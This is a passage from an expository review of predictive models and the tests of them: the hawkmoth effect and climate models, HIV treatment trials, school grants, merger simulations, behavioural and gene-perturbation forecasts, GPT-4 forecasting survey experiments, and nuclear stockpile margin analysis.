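Whatever the current number of fish, the two equations never disagree about the following week by more than 0.005. Starting both from exactly 0.2, so that there is no error in the starting state, gives these results:

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.97 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| Truth | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.93 |

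The forecast is good for about four weeks and useless by the seventh, which fits the formula at the start of this section. The wrong equation adds an error of up to 0.005 each week, and the pond's dynamics roughly double any existing error each week, so a is about 2. With these values, the formula gives a maximum error of 0.075 after four weeks. After eight weeks, the maximum is larger than the whole range from 0 to 1.

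Frigg and colleagues then took 1,024 starting values consistent with a measurement, as a weather service would, ran each through both equations, and compared the resulting probabilities. These were similar after two and four weeks but hardly overlapped after eight, when the forecast gave a very low probability to what actually happened. The team repeated this from 2,048 starting points and found that the eight-week forecast probabilities were about right in only a quarter of cases and seriously misleading in almost half.

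In the next part of the story, the forecaster opens a casino that takes bets on the number of fish four weeks ahead, when the forecasts still look good. The odds would be fair if the forecaster's probabilities were right. Nine gamblers start with £1,000 each and bet a tenth of their money every round. One always bets on events with a stated probability above a half, another on events between a quarter and a half, and so on down. None of them knows anything that the casino doesn't. After 2,500 rounds, seven of the nine had at least ten times their original money. When Frigg and colleagues gave the casino £1 million and ran the game from each of the 2,048 starting points, most casinos went bust within a few rounds, and the last one did so after 40.

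The losses probably come mainly from events that the model considers almost impossible. At fair odds, a £100 bet on a one-in-a-thousand event pays £100,000, so a casino that underestimates the probability of such events loses its capital quickly. Insurers face the same danger, as Frigg and colleagues point out.

Erica Thompson, a co-author of *Escape from model-land*, named this sensitivity to a model's structure the *hawkmoth effect* in 2013, by analogy with the butterfly effect. Frigg and colleagues consider it the more serious problem, because replacing a single forecast with probabilities deals with the butterfly effect but not the hawkmoth effect. Running several different models doesn't obviously solve it either. Thompson and Smith point out that forecasters can sample the starting states that fit their measurements, but nobody can list all the possible equations, so it isn't clear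 why the spread of results from a handful of models should count as a probability distribution.

The pond example suggests that the forecast's probabilities are most misleading when the initial measurement is more precise than the equation. The doubling widens the ensemble as fast as it increases the error from the wrong equation. If the initial measurement could be wrong by much more than 0.005, the ensemble starts out wide and the truth tends to stay inside it, so the forecast becomes vague but not misleading.

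A long-range forecaster may not need week-by-week accuracy. When Frigg and colleagues simulated the pond for 16 and then 32 weeks, the two sets of probabilities became similar again, because both had settled into the pond's long-run pattern. Climate modelers hope for roughly the same thing. Frigg and colleagues reply that forecasters can't count on this in general, because two similar equations need not have similar long-run patterns.

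### How common is the effect?

Frigg and colleagues use *structural stability* to argue that the pond is not a special case. A system is structurally stable if every sufficiently small change to its equations leaves the overall pattern of its behaviour the same, apart from some stretching. Stephen Smale proved in 1966 that some systems are not structurally stable and that no stable system closely resembles them. Most models of natural systems are nonlinear, meaning that changes in their output are not proportional to changes in their input. Frigg and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a nonlinear model for prediction should first have to show that it is stable. They concede that the link between instability and bad probabilities is plausible but unproved.

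Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2018), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, agree that the hawkmoth effect sometimes happens. For example, seven to ten days before Hurricane Sandy hit the United States in 2012, the European weather centre's ensemble predicted that it would come ashore around New York, while the American ensemble predicted that it would go out to sea. They also accept that errors in weather forecasts grow mainly because of the models' structure, not the starting state. But they deny that mathematics shows the effect to be normal.

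Nabergall and colleagues' best argument is that lacking structural stability, the property Smale's theorem concerns, is much weaker than the butterfly effect. If a system lacks structural stability, at least one equation close to it behaves differently, but the difference may be tiny or take a very long time to appear, and all the other nearby equations may be harmless. With the butterfly effect, almost every nearby starting state diverges, at a rate that can be calculated. According to Nabergall and colleagues, the solar system lacks structural stability, yet astronomers predict the planets' positions extremely well. The theorem also covers only systems in which each state has exactly one possible predecessor. It therefore doesn't apply to the forecaster's pond, where 0.3 and 0.7 both lead to 0.84.

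They also object to the claim that the two pond equations are close. A modeller can add almost any formula to an equation and keep the one-step difference below 0.005 by making the added term small enough. Some of the resulting equations will diverge widely from the original and others will stay close to it indefinitely, so one example shows little about a typical modelling error. In another paper, Frigg and his co-authors used a slightly different version of the true equation and reported the same maximum difference of 0.005. Nabergall and colleagues calculate that it was 0.04.

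The point about typical errors seems right, but the complaint about this pair is weaker. Nabergall and colleagues show that the added term becomes large when r is below 0 or above 1, values that no fish population can have. Between 0 and 1, even the slopes of the two curves never differ by more than 0.08, which most people would call a small error given that the slopes range from about 4 to about −4.

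*Climate Models and the Irrelevance of Chaos* (Dethier, 2021) argues that what matters is whether an answer is *safe*, meaning that it would stay about the same if the modeller replaced an assumption with another that the evidence supports about equally well. Both sides have instead been arguing about chaos, which doesn't determine whether a system is predictable in practice. The solar system is chaotic, but small differences take about five million years to grow by a factor of 2.7, which doesn't matter to anyone predicting an eclipse. A system with no chaos is still unpredictable in practice if the initial uncertainty is too large.

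Dethier's example is the law of gravity. A planet's orbit is almost a circle, so with seventeenth-century instruments it was nearly impossible to distinguish an ellipse with the sun at a focus from one with the sun at its centre. If the sun is at a focus, gravity weakens with the square of the distance, but if it is at the centre, gravity strengthens in proportion to the distance. Someone who used only the shape of the orbit would have had very poor evidence for either law, although no error was growing over time. The two invented climate models in the section on testing against the past fail in the same way.

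On this reading, the hawkmoth argument explains why climate models are not more precise, and why projections for a single town or small country are likely to remain unreliable for a long time. It gives little reason to doubt the models' global results, since direct tests are far better evidence about those. Dethier (2023), in *Against "Possibilist" Interpretations of Climate Models*, also rejects Katzav's proposal to treat models as showing only what is possible. Dethier argues that this conflicts with practices that have worked in climate science and leaves scientists unable to correct for biases they know about.

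Lam defends a weaker version of the claim that structural stability matters. Whether a model is structurally stable does not show how large its errors will be or how soon they will appear, but a model whose behaviour differs in kind from the climate's may still mislead people. Lam therefore recommends checking that the particular result a decision depends on survives small changes to the model. Lam also notes that Smale's theorem does not imply that most systems, in the probabilistic sense of "most", are unstable. So Thompson and Smith seem to go too far when they write that a slightly wrong model loses its match with reality "with probability one".

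Frigg and Smith, who both co-wrote the 2014 paper, replied in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths* (2022) that the criticisms fail. They maintain that structural error places limits in principle on probability forecasts if the model's dynamics are structurally unstable. This conditional claim is easier to defend than the 2014 paper's, which covered any nonlinear model with "only the slightest" structural error.

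Frigg and colleagues have shown that an almost perfect equation can produce confident but badly wrong probabilities, and that a forecaster who has only the model can't tell when this is happening. They have not shown how often it happens in climate models, or after how many years. Nabergall and colleagues have shown that those questions can't be answered from the theorem, but they haven't shown that the effect is rare. Their main evidence is modellers' experience that small changes, such as adjusting parameters, usually leave a model's simulated climate about the same. That experience is much less reassuring about missing processes than about parameters. Their own example is the ozone hole, which depends on chemical reactions on the surface of polar clouds, so a model without those reactions would not produce it from any starting state.

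### Forecasts made decades ahead

The alternative to mathematical argument is to check how long-range forecasts have turned out. Climate projections have done fairly well on global temperature, as an earlier section showed, but there is little evidence elsewhere. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* describes the American grant-maker's mostly unsuccessful attempt to learn from past forecasting exercises. Many forecasts were too vague to score, the information needed to check others was hard to find, and few forecasters had said how confident they were.

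In 1980, one forecast in the collection predicted that the world's population would grow by 55 per cent, from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The United Nations now estimates that the population reached about 6.2 billion, so the forecast was roughly 3 per cent too high after 25 years. The error in the annual growth rate was only about a tenth of a percentage point. Simply extending the growth rate of the mid-1970s, about 1.8 per cent a year, would have given 6.4 billion, which is almost as accurate. Both methods did well because population changes slowly. Many of the people who will be alive in 25 years have already been born.

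Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) deliberately chose slow-changing subjects for *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*. In Philip Tetlock's earlier research, experts forecast political events one to five years ahead. Accuracy declined the further ahead they forecast, and specialists had trouble beating simple extrapolation. To give forecasters a fair chance over longer periods, the new study used things that change in 5 to 25 per cent of cases over 25 years. In 1988 and 1997, the researchers had asked people for the probability that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, with a test explosion as proof, within 5, 10 and 25 years. They also scored forecasts about changes to national borders. The last results came in 2022.

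Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, and accuracy fell faster over time on the subjects where specialists had no advantage. That suggests knowledge can slow the decline, at least when the causes are stable and people understand them. Specialists may still be inaccurate, since they were only compared with generalists.

Forecasting over several horizons is also partly a matter of arithmetic. If an event has a constant probability f each year, and each year is independent, then the probability that it happens at least once in T years is

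1 − (1 − f)^T.

A 1 per cent annual risk becomes 22 per cent over 25 years and 63 per cent over a century. Tetlock and colleagues explain that some people just add the annual risks, getting 100 per cent for the century, while others in effect average them, getting 1 per cent. Small errors in the annual figure also grow, so someone who puts the risk at 2 per cent a year instead of 1 gets 40 per cent over 25 years instead of 22. Two mistakes can also offset each other. A forecaster who starts much too high, at 50 per cent for five years, but raises the figure only to 60 per cent for 25 years may still score reasonably well.

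The researchers acknowledge that the study had small samples, a crude definition of expertise and a flawed probability scale, and that it gave people little time to think. It also rests on few events. Between 1988 and 2022, only India, Pakistan and North Korea declared themselves nuclear powers and carried out a test. To see how much the results depended on how history turned out, the researchers rescored the forecasts with different outcomes. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

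In 1997 the researchers also asked for the probability of nuclear war over the next 50 and 100 years. Nobody can fully score the 100-year answers until 2097.

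## How well have models predicted interventions that were later tried?

Researchers have modelled some actions that nobody had tried at the time but that have since gone ahead, so their predictions can be compared with the results. The Castle Bravo test was one such action. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo, which a later section covers, gave climate modellers a similar check. The cases in this section come from health, economics, psychology and biology.

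A model can correctly predict whether an action helps or harms, how several options rank, or how large the effect is. As the earlier vaccine example showed, it can be good enough for ranking options and still get the size of the effect wrong.

### Treating HIV to stop it spreading

Antiretroviral drugs reduce the amount of HIV in patients' blood, which makes them less likely to infect others. In 2009 Reuben Granich and colleagues, including senior staff of the World Health Organization, modelled what would happen if South Africa tested every adult once a year and immediately treated everyone with HIV. At the time, doctors usually delayed treatment until a patient's immune system had weakened. According to *When to start antiretroviral treatment?*, a history of the debate, the model predicted that new infections would fall below one per 1,000 people a year, the level modellers treat as elimination,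 by 2016, or within ten years of full implementation.

*Highly active antiretroviral treatment for the prevention of HIV transmission* gives the modellers' reasoning. They estimated that each infected person infects about seven others over a life expectancy of ten years, or 0.7 a year. An epidemic dies out if each person infects fewer than one other. Suppose everyone starts treatment after one year, and treatment makes them 99 per cent less infectious for the other nine. Each person then infects

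0.7 + 9 × 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.76

others, and the epidemic shrinks. If treatment makes people only 90 per cent less infectious, the figure is

0.7 + 9 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 1.33

and the epidemic continues. The real model was more detailed, but it did assume 99 per cent.

Other modellers were less optimistic. Cori, Ayles and colleagues (2014), in *HPTN 071 (PopART)*, assumed 90 per cent, and that 70 per cent of untreated people would start treatment each year, compared with 92 per cent in Granich's model. They found that the policy would greatly reduce new infections without eliminating HIV. Eaton, Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *HIV Treatment as Prevention*, simulated the same treatment programme in twelve models, with 80 per cent of infected people starting treatment about a year after becoming eligible. After eight years, new infections in the models were 35 to 54 per cent lower than with no treatment.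 The projections differed much more for the following decades. *Elimination of HIV in South Africa through Expanded Access to Antiretroviral Therapy* concluded that elimination would probably take about three times as long as Granich's model implied. The extra benefit of treating everyone also shrank as the models became more detailed, from 1,800 infections prevented per 100,000 people a year in the simplest to 100 in the most detailed.

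*Assessment of epidemic projections using recent HIV survey data in South Africa* (Eaton, Bacaër and colleagues, 2015) compared the projections of ten HIV models with a 2012 national survey. All ten underestimated the share of adults living with HIV. Eight projected that the share would stay level or fall after 2008, but survey estimates rose from 16.9 to 18.8 per cent. The models correctly projected a fall among young adults and a rise among people over 50. Wilson (2015) commented in *Can we know in advance whether models will get it right?* that they got many details right but the big picture wrong.

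### What the HIV trials found

One of the ten was the model that Cori and colleagues used to plan PopART, the largest HIV prevention trial ever run. Researchers sorted 21 communities in Zambia and South Africa, home to about a million people, into seven matched sets of three. In each set, they randomly chose one community to receive ordinary care. In the other two, health workers visited homes every year, offered HIV tests and helped people get to a clinic. One of these two communities offered immediate treatment to everyone with HIV, while the other followed national guidelines, which at first reserved treatment for people with weakened immune systems.

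Cori and colleagues predicted that, if the health workers met their targets, new infections over three years would be 61 to 62 per cent lower than under ordinary care in the immediate-treatment communities and 25 to 26 per cent lower in the guideline communities. Hayes, Donnell and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of a universal testing and treatment intervention on HIV incidence*, found reductions of 7 per cent in the immediate-treatment communities and 30 per cent in the guideline communities, the reverse of the predicted order. The 7 per cent result is compatible with no effect, as its uncertainty range runs from a 26 per cent reduction to an 18 per cent increase.

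Part of the error came from the inputs. National guidelines changed during the trial and from 2016 covered everyone with HIV, so the two programmes became the same and the ordinary-care communities also got more treatment. Probert, Sauter and colleagues (2022), in *Projected outcomes of universal testing and treatment in a generalised HIV epidemic*, allowed for this by using a newer model with the actual home visits and guidelines. Before seeing the results, they lodged predictions of 41 per cent for immediate treatment and 30 per cent for the guideline communities. This is close to the rerun with real inputs that Howerton and Lessler recommend, although they used a different model. Correct inputs removed some of the error for immediate treatment, but most of it remained.

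After seeing the results, Probert and colleagues refitted the model with additional data, and its estimate for immediate treatment fell to 27 per cent. Even in this hindcast, the trial's 7 per cent was lower than about 97 per cent of the simulations. They give one reason for the gap that applies to many models. Before the results came out, they had compared each community with a simulation of the same community without the programme. The trial compared it with a different community, which could have had more or fewer infections for reasons unrelated to the programme.

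The trial's figure may be less reliable than the models' predictions. After two years, 28.1 per cent of people with HIV in the immediate-treatment communities had more than a very low level of virus, compared with 32.5 per cent in the guideline communities and 39.8 per cent under ordinary care. If new infections were proportional to these shares, they would have been 29 per cent lower with immediate treatment than under ordinary care (1 − 28.1/39.8) and 18 per cent lower in the guideline communities. The models predicted this ranking. Hayes and colleagues accept that the difference between the two programmes could be due to chance, as each had only seven communities. Pooling them gives a reduction in new infections of about 20 per cent. But *A survey weighted analysis of HPTN 071 (PopART) primary outcome* reweighted the sample to match the communities' age and sex mix and still found no effect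 of immediate treatment.

Another trial, ANRS 12249 in rural South Africa, offered home HIV testing in all 22 of its areas and immediate treatment in half of them. Its planners designed it to detect a 34 per cent reduction in new infections. *Opportunities and Challenges in HIV Treatment as Prevention Research* (Tanser, Kim and colleagues, 2020) reports that the rate of new infections was practically the same in both halves, as was the share of people with HIV on treatment, at about 53 per cent. Many people who tested positive did not go to the trial's clinics, partly because neighbours would see them there. The trial therefore showed that offering treatment to everyone was not enough to get more people treated, but it couldn't show what happens to new infections when more people are treated.

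In SEARCH, a trial in Uganda and Kenya, researchers tested people for HIV at the start in all 32 communities, including those that did not receive the full programme. *Predicting HIV Incidence in the SEARCH Trial* reports a prediction, made before the results, that the programme would reduce new infections by between 4 and 40 per cent. The observed reduction was about 5 per cent, and the true effect could have been zero. The model deserves little credit for this, because a range that wide would have fitted almost any outcome short of harm or elimination. The modellers also estimate that the programme cut infections by up to 43 per cent compared with communities that had no testing at the start. The trial included no such communities, so that figure is also a model prediction.

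The two groups of villages in the Botswana trial did differ in testing. Havlir, Lockman and colleagues (2020) report in *What do the Universal Test and Treat trials tell us* that new infections were about 30 per cent lower in the villages with the programme.

The trials support the models' prediction that expanding treatment reduces new infections. Infections fell where a programme got clearly more people onto effective treatment than in the comparison group, apart from the puzzling result in PopART. In a population next to the ANRS 12249 area, Tanser and colleagues report a 43 per cent fall in new infections as treatment expanded. The models were much less reliable at predicting how many extra people would get treatment, which depended on clinics, stigma and government policy. No trial ran long enough to test Granich's ten-year prediction directly. But Probert and colleagues project that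 even if the PopART programme had continued until 2030, its communities would still have 3.6 new infections a year per 1,000 people, well above the elimination level.

### School grants in Mexico

Economists have run some of the cleanest tests of whether a model can predict the effects of an untried policy, the kind of prediction the Lucas critique warns about. In the late 1990s the Mexican government began paying poor rural families whose children attended school. Its programme, PROGRESA, started in some randomly chosen villages and reached others later. In *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (2006), Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin fitted a model of families' decisions without using data on families who had received the grants, then compared its predictions with the trial's results.

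It may seem impossible to learn the effect of a grant from families who never had one. A later paper of theirs, *Ex Ante Evaluation of Social Programs* (2008), shows how it can work. Let y be the parents' income, w the wage a child could earn, and g the grant. A family has y + g if the child goes to school and y + w if the child works. Now take a family with no grant whose parents earn y + g and whose child could earn w − g. It has y + g with the child in school and

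(y + g) + (w − g) = y + w

with the child at work, so it faces the same choice. For example, parents who earn 100 with a child who could earn 30 and a grant of 10 are in the same position as parents who earn 110 with a child who could earn 20 and no grant. Wages differ between villages, so the data contain families of both kinds.

The predictions of Todd and Wolpin's 2006 model tracked the trial's results. The simpler method in the 2008 paper came fairly close for girls aged 12 to 15, including the larger effects at older ages, but tended to overstate the effect for boys. Todd and Wolpin also used the 2006 model to look for a better set of grants, and found one that it predicted would raise schooling more for about the same cost. The model's accuracy on the trial makes that prediction more credible, but those grants were not tried in the trial.

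The method assumes that families treat a grant like any other money, which a trial in Morocco gives some reason to doubt. Najy Benhassine and colleagues reported in 2015 that payments merely labelled as help with education raised school attendance, and that making them conditional on attendance added almost nothing. In the algebra above, an unconditional payment leaves the gain from sending the child to work unchanged, so it should have a weaker effect than a conditional one.

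### From one country to another

A government can try to use the results of a trial in another country. Gechter, Samii and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Evaluating Ex Ante Counterfactual Predictions Using Ex Post Causal Inference*. They used the Mexican trial and data on Moroccan families without grants to decide which Moroccan children should get grants, then used the Moroccan trial to see how good each choice was.

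How well a model scores depends on the decision it informs. Suppose that paying grants to a group of children is worthwhile if it raises enrolment by at least 5 percentage points, and that the true gain is 6. A prediction of 20 would lead to the right choice, while a prediction of 4 would lead to the wrong one despite being much more accurate.

Gechter and colleagues compared four methods. The best two did about equally well, although they chose rather different children to treat. One predicted that Moroccan children would see the same effect as Mexican children of the same age and sex. The other was an economic model that combined Moroccan data with data from the Mexican trial. A machine-learning method did worse because it picked up finer differences between types of children that were specific to Mexico. Gechter and colleagues call these results preliminary because they cover only one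 pair of countries.

Dehejia, Pop-Eleches and Samii (2018), in *From Local to Global*, had far more countries to work with, using census data on more than 100 repetitions of one natural experiment in different countries and years. Parents whose first two children are the same sex are more likely to have a third, and because chance largely decides a child's sex, this can be used to estimate how family size affects mothers' employment. The effects varied a good deal. Facts about the country, such as how many women there worked, helped more to predict the effect in a new place than facts about the individual mothers. The data included few facts about each mother, which may exaggerate this gap, but the result suggests that reweighting for age and sex, as in the hospital example earlier, can miss the differences that matter most.

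### Prices after mergers

Competition authorities sometimes have to decide whether to allow a merger before anyone can see its effect on prices. One tool is merger simulation, in which an economist estimates how customers switch between products when prices change, assumes that each firm sets the most profitable price, and then recalculates prices with the two firms under one owner. The recalculated prices are normally higher, because some customers who leave one product switch to the other, which the same company now owns.

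Suppose two firms each have a cost of 10 per item and sell 40 items at a price of 20. Here are two descriptions of the first firm's customers, with the second firm's customers behaving the same way in reverse:

- sales = 80 − 4 × own price + 2 × rival's price
- sales = 100 − 4 × own price + 1 × rival's price.

Both formulas fit the current prices and sales exactly, and in both, 20 is each firm's most profitable price. After a merger, the most profitable price is 25 with the first formula, a rise of 25 per cent, and about 21.70 with the second, a rise of 8 per cent. An accurate prediction therefore depends on how well the economist has measured switching between the two products.

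In *Evaluating the Performance of Merger Simulation* (2006), Craig Peters compared simulations of five American airline mergers from the 1980s with what happened to fares. Fares rose after all five, as predicted, but often not by the predicted amount. When Continental bought People Express, a struggling discount airline, fares on the routes they shared rose by about 29 per cent, the largest rise of the five, although the simulated rise of 6 per cent was the smallest. Peters attributes most of the errors to changes in the airlines' costs or in how hard they competed, both of which the simulations held fixed.

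A simulation of a merger between two sellers of painkillers in Sweden did better. Jonas Björnerstedt and Frank Verboven found in *Does Merger Simulation Work?* (2016) that the merging firms raised prices by about 40 per cent, which was fairly close to what the simulation predicted on average. The simulation also predicted a larger percentage rise for the smaller firm, but both raised their prices by a similar percentage. It underestimated how much competitors would raise their prices.

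The models' weak point seems to be their assumption that firms will go on competing as before. In 2008 the brewers Miller and Coors combined their American businesses, and prices then jumped for their beers and for those of their main rival, Anheuser-Busch. Nathan Miller and Matthew Weinberg estimated in 2017 that prices were 6 to 8 per cent higher than they would have been if each company had kept setting prices independently. The merger had probably made it easier for the companies to coordinate their prices. Researchers can use data from before a merger to estimate how customers switch between beers, but not to tell whether the remaining brewers will stop undercutting each other.

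### What experts expect from behavioural experiments

People also predict the effects of interventions without a formal model. For *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope asked 208 academic experts to forecast how hard people would work at a dull typing task under 15 different incentives, such as higher pay, a donation to charity or a comparison with other workers. The experts saw the results for three other incentives as a guide. Their average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the results and was more accurate than 96 per cent of the individual experts. Senior and highly cited academics did no better than the others. Students and other non-experts were less accurate about the size of the effects but ranked the incentives about as well as the experts.

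The experts' skill at ranking interventions did not carry over to a harder test, described in *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (2021) by Katherine Milkman and colleagues. Teams of scientists designed 54 four-week programmes to get about 61,000 members of an American gym chain to exercise more, using reminders, small rewards and other devices. Forty-five per cent of the programmes clearly increased weekly gym visits, by 9 to 27 per cent. The best one gave a small bonus to people who came back after missing a planned workout. Outside forecasters, including behavioural scientists, greatly overestimated the programmes' effects, and their forecasts were almost no guide to which programmes would work best.

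This doesn't show that the forecasters knew nothing. The programmes were similar to each other, and with roughly a thousand people in each, chance had a strong influence on the measured effects. If true effects differ from one another by a typical amount T, and measurement adds a random error of typical size N, then even a perfect forecaster's correlation with the measured results is only

T ÷ √(T² + N²).

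If N is twice T, that is 0.45. The incentives in the typing experiment differed much more, and a forecaster could reason that people type faster for more money.

In a later experiment, published in 2022, Milkman and colleagues sent 22 text messages about flu vaccination to nearly 700,000 pharmacy customers. The messages raised vaccination by 2 percentage points on average. The most effective one told people that a flu shot was waiting for them, but neither experts nor the public had predicted that it would work best.

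### Switching genes on and off

Biologists can now switch individual genes off, or turn up their activity, and measure how thousands of other genes respond. Nobody can test every combination of these changes, so several groups have built large neural networks to predict the results. Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders compared seven such models with simple baselines in a 2025 paper in *Nature Methods*.

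One test used data from an experiment that increased the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes in human leukaemia cells. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the other half. The baseline prediction for each pair was the sum of the changes that each gene caused alone. If gene A raises the activity of a third gene by 1 unit and gene B raises it by 0.5, the baseline predicts that both together will raise it by 1.5. None of the models beat this baseline. They were especially poor at finding pairs whose combined effect was larger than the sum, where a biologist would most want help.

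In the other test, models predicted the effects of targeting single genes that were missing from the training data. The baseline predicted the average response to the genes in the training data for every new gene, and no model consistently beat it. Training on large collections of undisturbed cells helped very little, whereas data from previous gene-switching experiments helped more, which fits the earlier distinction between observing and intervening.

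Other researchers think the scoring was at fault. Most genes hardly respond to any given change, so a score that counts every gene equally rewards predictions close to the average. Later in 2025, Henry Miller, Gabriel Mejia and colleagues argued that deep-learning models do beat the simple baselines on scores that focus on the genes that respond. That year the Arc Institute in California also released State, a model trained on more than 100 million cells from such experiments. It beat simple baselines at predicting how a known intervention would affect a new type of cell. That is easier than predicting the effect of switching off a gene nobody has switched off before, because the model's training data already include the intervention in other types of cell.

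### Language models as forecasters

In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could predict the results of 70 American survey experiments with 476 measured effects. In each experiment, people read some text and then answered questions. The researchers had GPT-4 simulate the answers of people who had read the different texts, and took the difference between the simulated answers as the predicted effect.

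GPT-4's predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. GPT-4 may have read the published results during training, but the correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies, so memory can't explain its accuracy. It exaggerated the size of the effects and was less accurate on a separate set of nine megastudies. A correlation across many different experiments also partly reflects knowing which kinds of experiment have large effects. Choosing between five versions of one message requires ranking effects within a single experiment, which is harder.

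Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues gave language models and human experts two versions of a neuroscience study's summary, one with the real result and one with an altered one, and asked which was real. The models were right 81 per cent of the time on average and the experts 63 per cent. Today's models are much stronger than the ones in these studies, so the figures probably understate what language models can now do. But nearly all the evidence comes from short, small-scale experiments of kinds that researchers have run many times.

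### Direction, ranking and size

The table lists the cases in which a specific prediction was later tested. It also includes merger simulations that economists ran after the merger, using only data from before it. A dash means the test gives no clear answer.

| Case | Predicted | Observed | Direction right? | Ranking right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopART, immediate treatment | 61–62% fewer infections, later 41% | 7% fewer, could be zero | Unclear | No |
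| PopART, treatment by guidelines | 25–26% fewer, later 30% | 30% fewer | Yes | No |
| ANRS 12249 | 34% fewer (planning figure) | No difference | Unclear | – |
| SEARCH | 4–40% fewer | About 5% fewer, could be zero | Unclear | – |
| School grants, Mexico | Higher attendance | Close for girls, smaller than predicted for boys | Yes | Mostly |
| Five airline mergers | Higher fares (6% for Continental) | Higher fares (29% for Continental) | Yes | No |
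| Swedish painkillers | Large price rise | About 40% | Yes | No |
| Typing task, 15 incentives | Average expert forecast | Correlation of 0.77 | – | Mostly |
| 54 gym programmes | Large gains | 9–27% more visits for the 45% that clearly worked | Yes, on average | No |
| Pairs of genes | Neural networks' forecasts | Adding single effects did as well or better | – | – |
| Survey experiments | GPT-4's forecasts | Correlation of 0.85, effects smaller | Mostly | Mostly |

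Models got the direction of the effect right most often, and no result clearly pointed the other way. This is less impressive than it looks because researchers mostly test programmes they expect to help, and mergers between competitors seldom lower prices. Someone who always predicted that a programme would help a little, or that a merger would raise prices, would have done just as well on direction.

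Forecasters ranked options well when they were very different and badly when they were variations on one idea, such as 54 ways to encourage gym members or two versions of the same HIV programme. Predictions of effect size were also unreliable. They were close for PopART's guideline communities, Mexican girls and the Swedish firms' average price rise, but the fare rise after the Continental merger was more than four times the simulated one. Forecasts of health and behaviour programmes were usually too optimistic, while the merger simulations sometimes predicted too small a price rise.

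The cases are too few to turn these impressions into percentages, and several overlap. They do suggest that a government should put more weight on the direction of a model's predicted effect than on its size, and be wary of fine distinctions between similar options.

### Which interventions get tested?

Researchers don't test a random sample of the interventions that someone might want to try, and this distorts the record of how well models predict.

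Funders tend to test the programmes that look most promising, which can make a model's predictions seem too high overall. Suppose ten programmes would each raise school attendance by 10 per cent, and a model predicts 15 per cent for five of them and 5 per cent for the rest. If a funder tests only the first five, the predictions will look 50 per cent too high. If the funder tested all ten, the model's average error would be zero. Some of the overprediction in the health and behaviour cases probably comes from this kind of selection. A government that picks the option with the highest predicted benefit will be disappointed for the same reason.

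Journals are also selective about which trials they publish. DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos compared trials of small behavioural interventions, or "nudges", in academic journals with all 126 trials that two American nudge units had run. The journal trials raised the desired behaviour by 8.7 percentage points on average, compared with 1.4 for the nudge units' trials. DellaVigna and Linos attribute much of the gap to journals' preference for striking results. Models that learn from published studies, as language models do, may therefore overestimate effects. Tests of models may be selected in a similar way, since a team whose model failed has less reason to publish the comparison.

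The choice of which interventions to test can also make models look worse than they are. Ethics committees allow a trial when experts are unsure whether the treatment works, so interventions with easily predicted effects don't get trials. The HIV trials went ahead partly because models disagreed about how much good universal treatment would do.

The biggest difference is between actions that people can test and actions that they cannot. Every intervention in the table could be compared with people, firms or cells that carried on as before, or with earlier data. Most were easy to stop. An action that affects everyone at once has no comparison group and is more likely to change the conditions assumed in the model, as happened on a small scale when the American brewers stopped competing so hard. The record in the table is therefore probably a better guide to the next school grant or vaccine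 campaign than to a global intervention, which models may well predict less accurately.

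## How is a model judged when no full test is possible?

Trials eventually checked most of the predictions in the last section. Some models are never checked this way, because a full test would be illegal, too dangerous or as large as the action itself. People who depend on such models have to use weaker evidence.

### Testing the parts

The United States conducted more than 1,000 nuclear tests before it stopped in 1992. Its warheads have since aged, and engineers have replaced some of their components, so nobody can assume that they still work as the tested ones did. Even so, according to the National Research Council, the directors of the three national weapons laboratories must write to the Secretary of Energy every year to assess whether the stockpile is safe, reliable and effective, and whether the country needs to resume testing.

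Since 2001 the nuclear weapons laboratories have used a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties. Eardley (2005), writing for JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, explained that engineers cannot check the warheads directly because testing has halted. Instead, they identify *gates*, the conditions that each stage of the explosion must meet for the next stage to work. For example, the primary of a thermonuclear warhead is a fission bomb whose energy sets off the secondary. If the primary's yield is too small, the secondary fails.

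Suppose the secondary needs a primary yield of 5 units, and simulations put the low end of the primary's yield at 8. (These numbers are invented.) The margin is

M = 8 − 5 = 3.

The true yield could be 1 unit lower than the estimate, and the true requirement could be 0.5 higher, so the uncertainty is

U = 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

The ratio of margin to uncertainty (M/U) is 2. Even if both estimates are wrong by their full uncertainty in the unfavorable direction, the primary produces 7 units and the secondary needs 5.5. If the ratio were below 1, the two ranges would overlap.

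A ratio of 2 can be more or less reassuring, depending on how U is defined. The National Research Council's *Use of the QMU Methodology* (2009) found that the laboratories had no agreed definition, and that U could stand for one standard deviation or two. If both errors follow bell curves, the primary in the example has about a 1 in 270 chance of falling short when U uses one standard deviation, and about a 1 in 25 million chance when it uses two.

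The committee called the method sound and valuable, and thought the ratio was most useful for tracking changes over time. Primaries use a gas that slowly decays, so designers can watch the ratio fall as the gas ages and decide when to replace the bottle. This can work even if the simulated yield is somewhat wrong, as long as the error stays about the same.

A warhead that was likely to pass each gate could still fail. With 20 gates and an independent 99 per cent chance of passing each, it would pass all of them only 82 per cent of the time. The laboratories also simulated the primary and the secondary separately, so a variation in one carried over to the other only if a designer entered it by hand.

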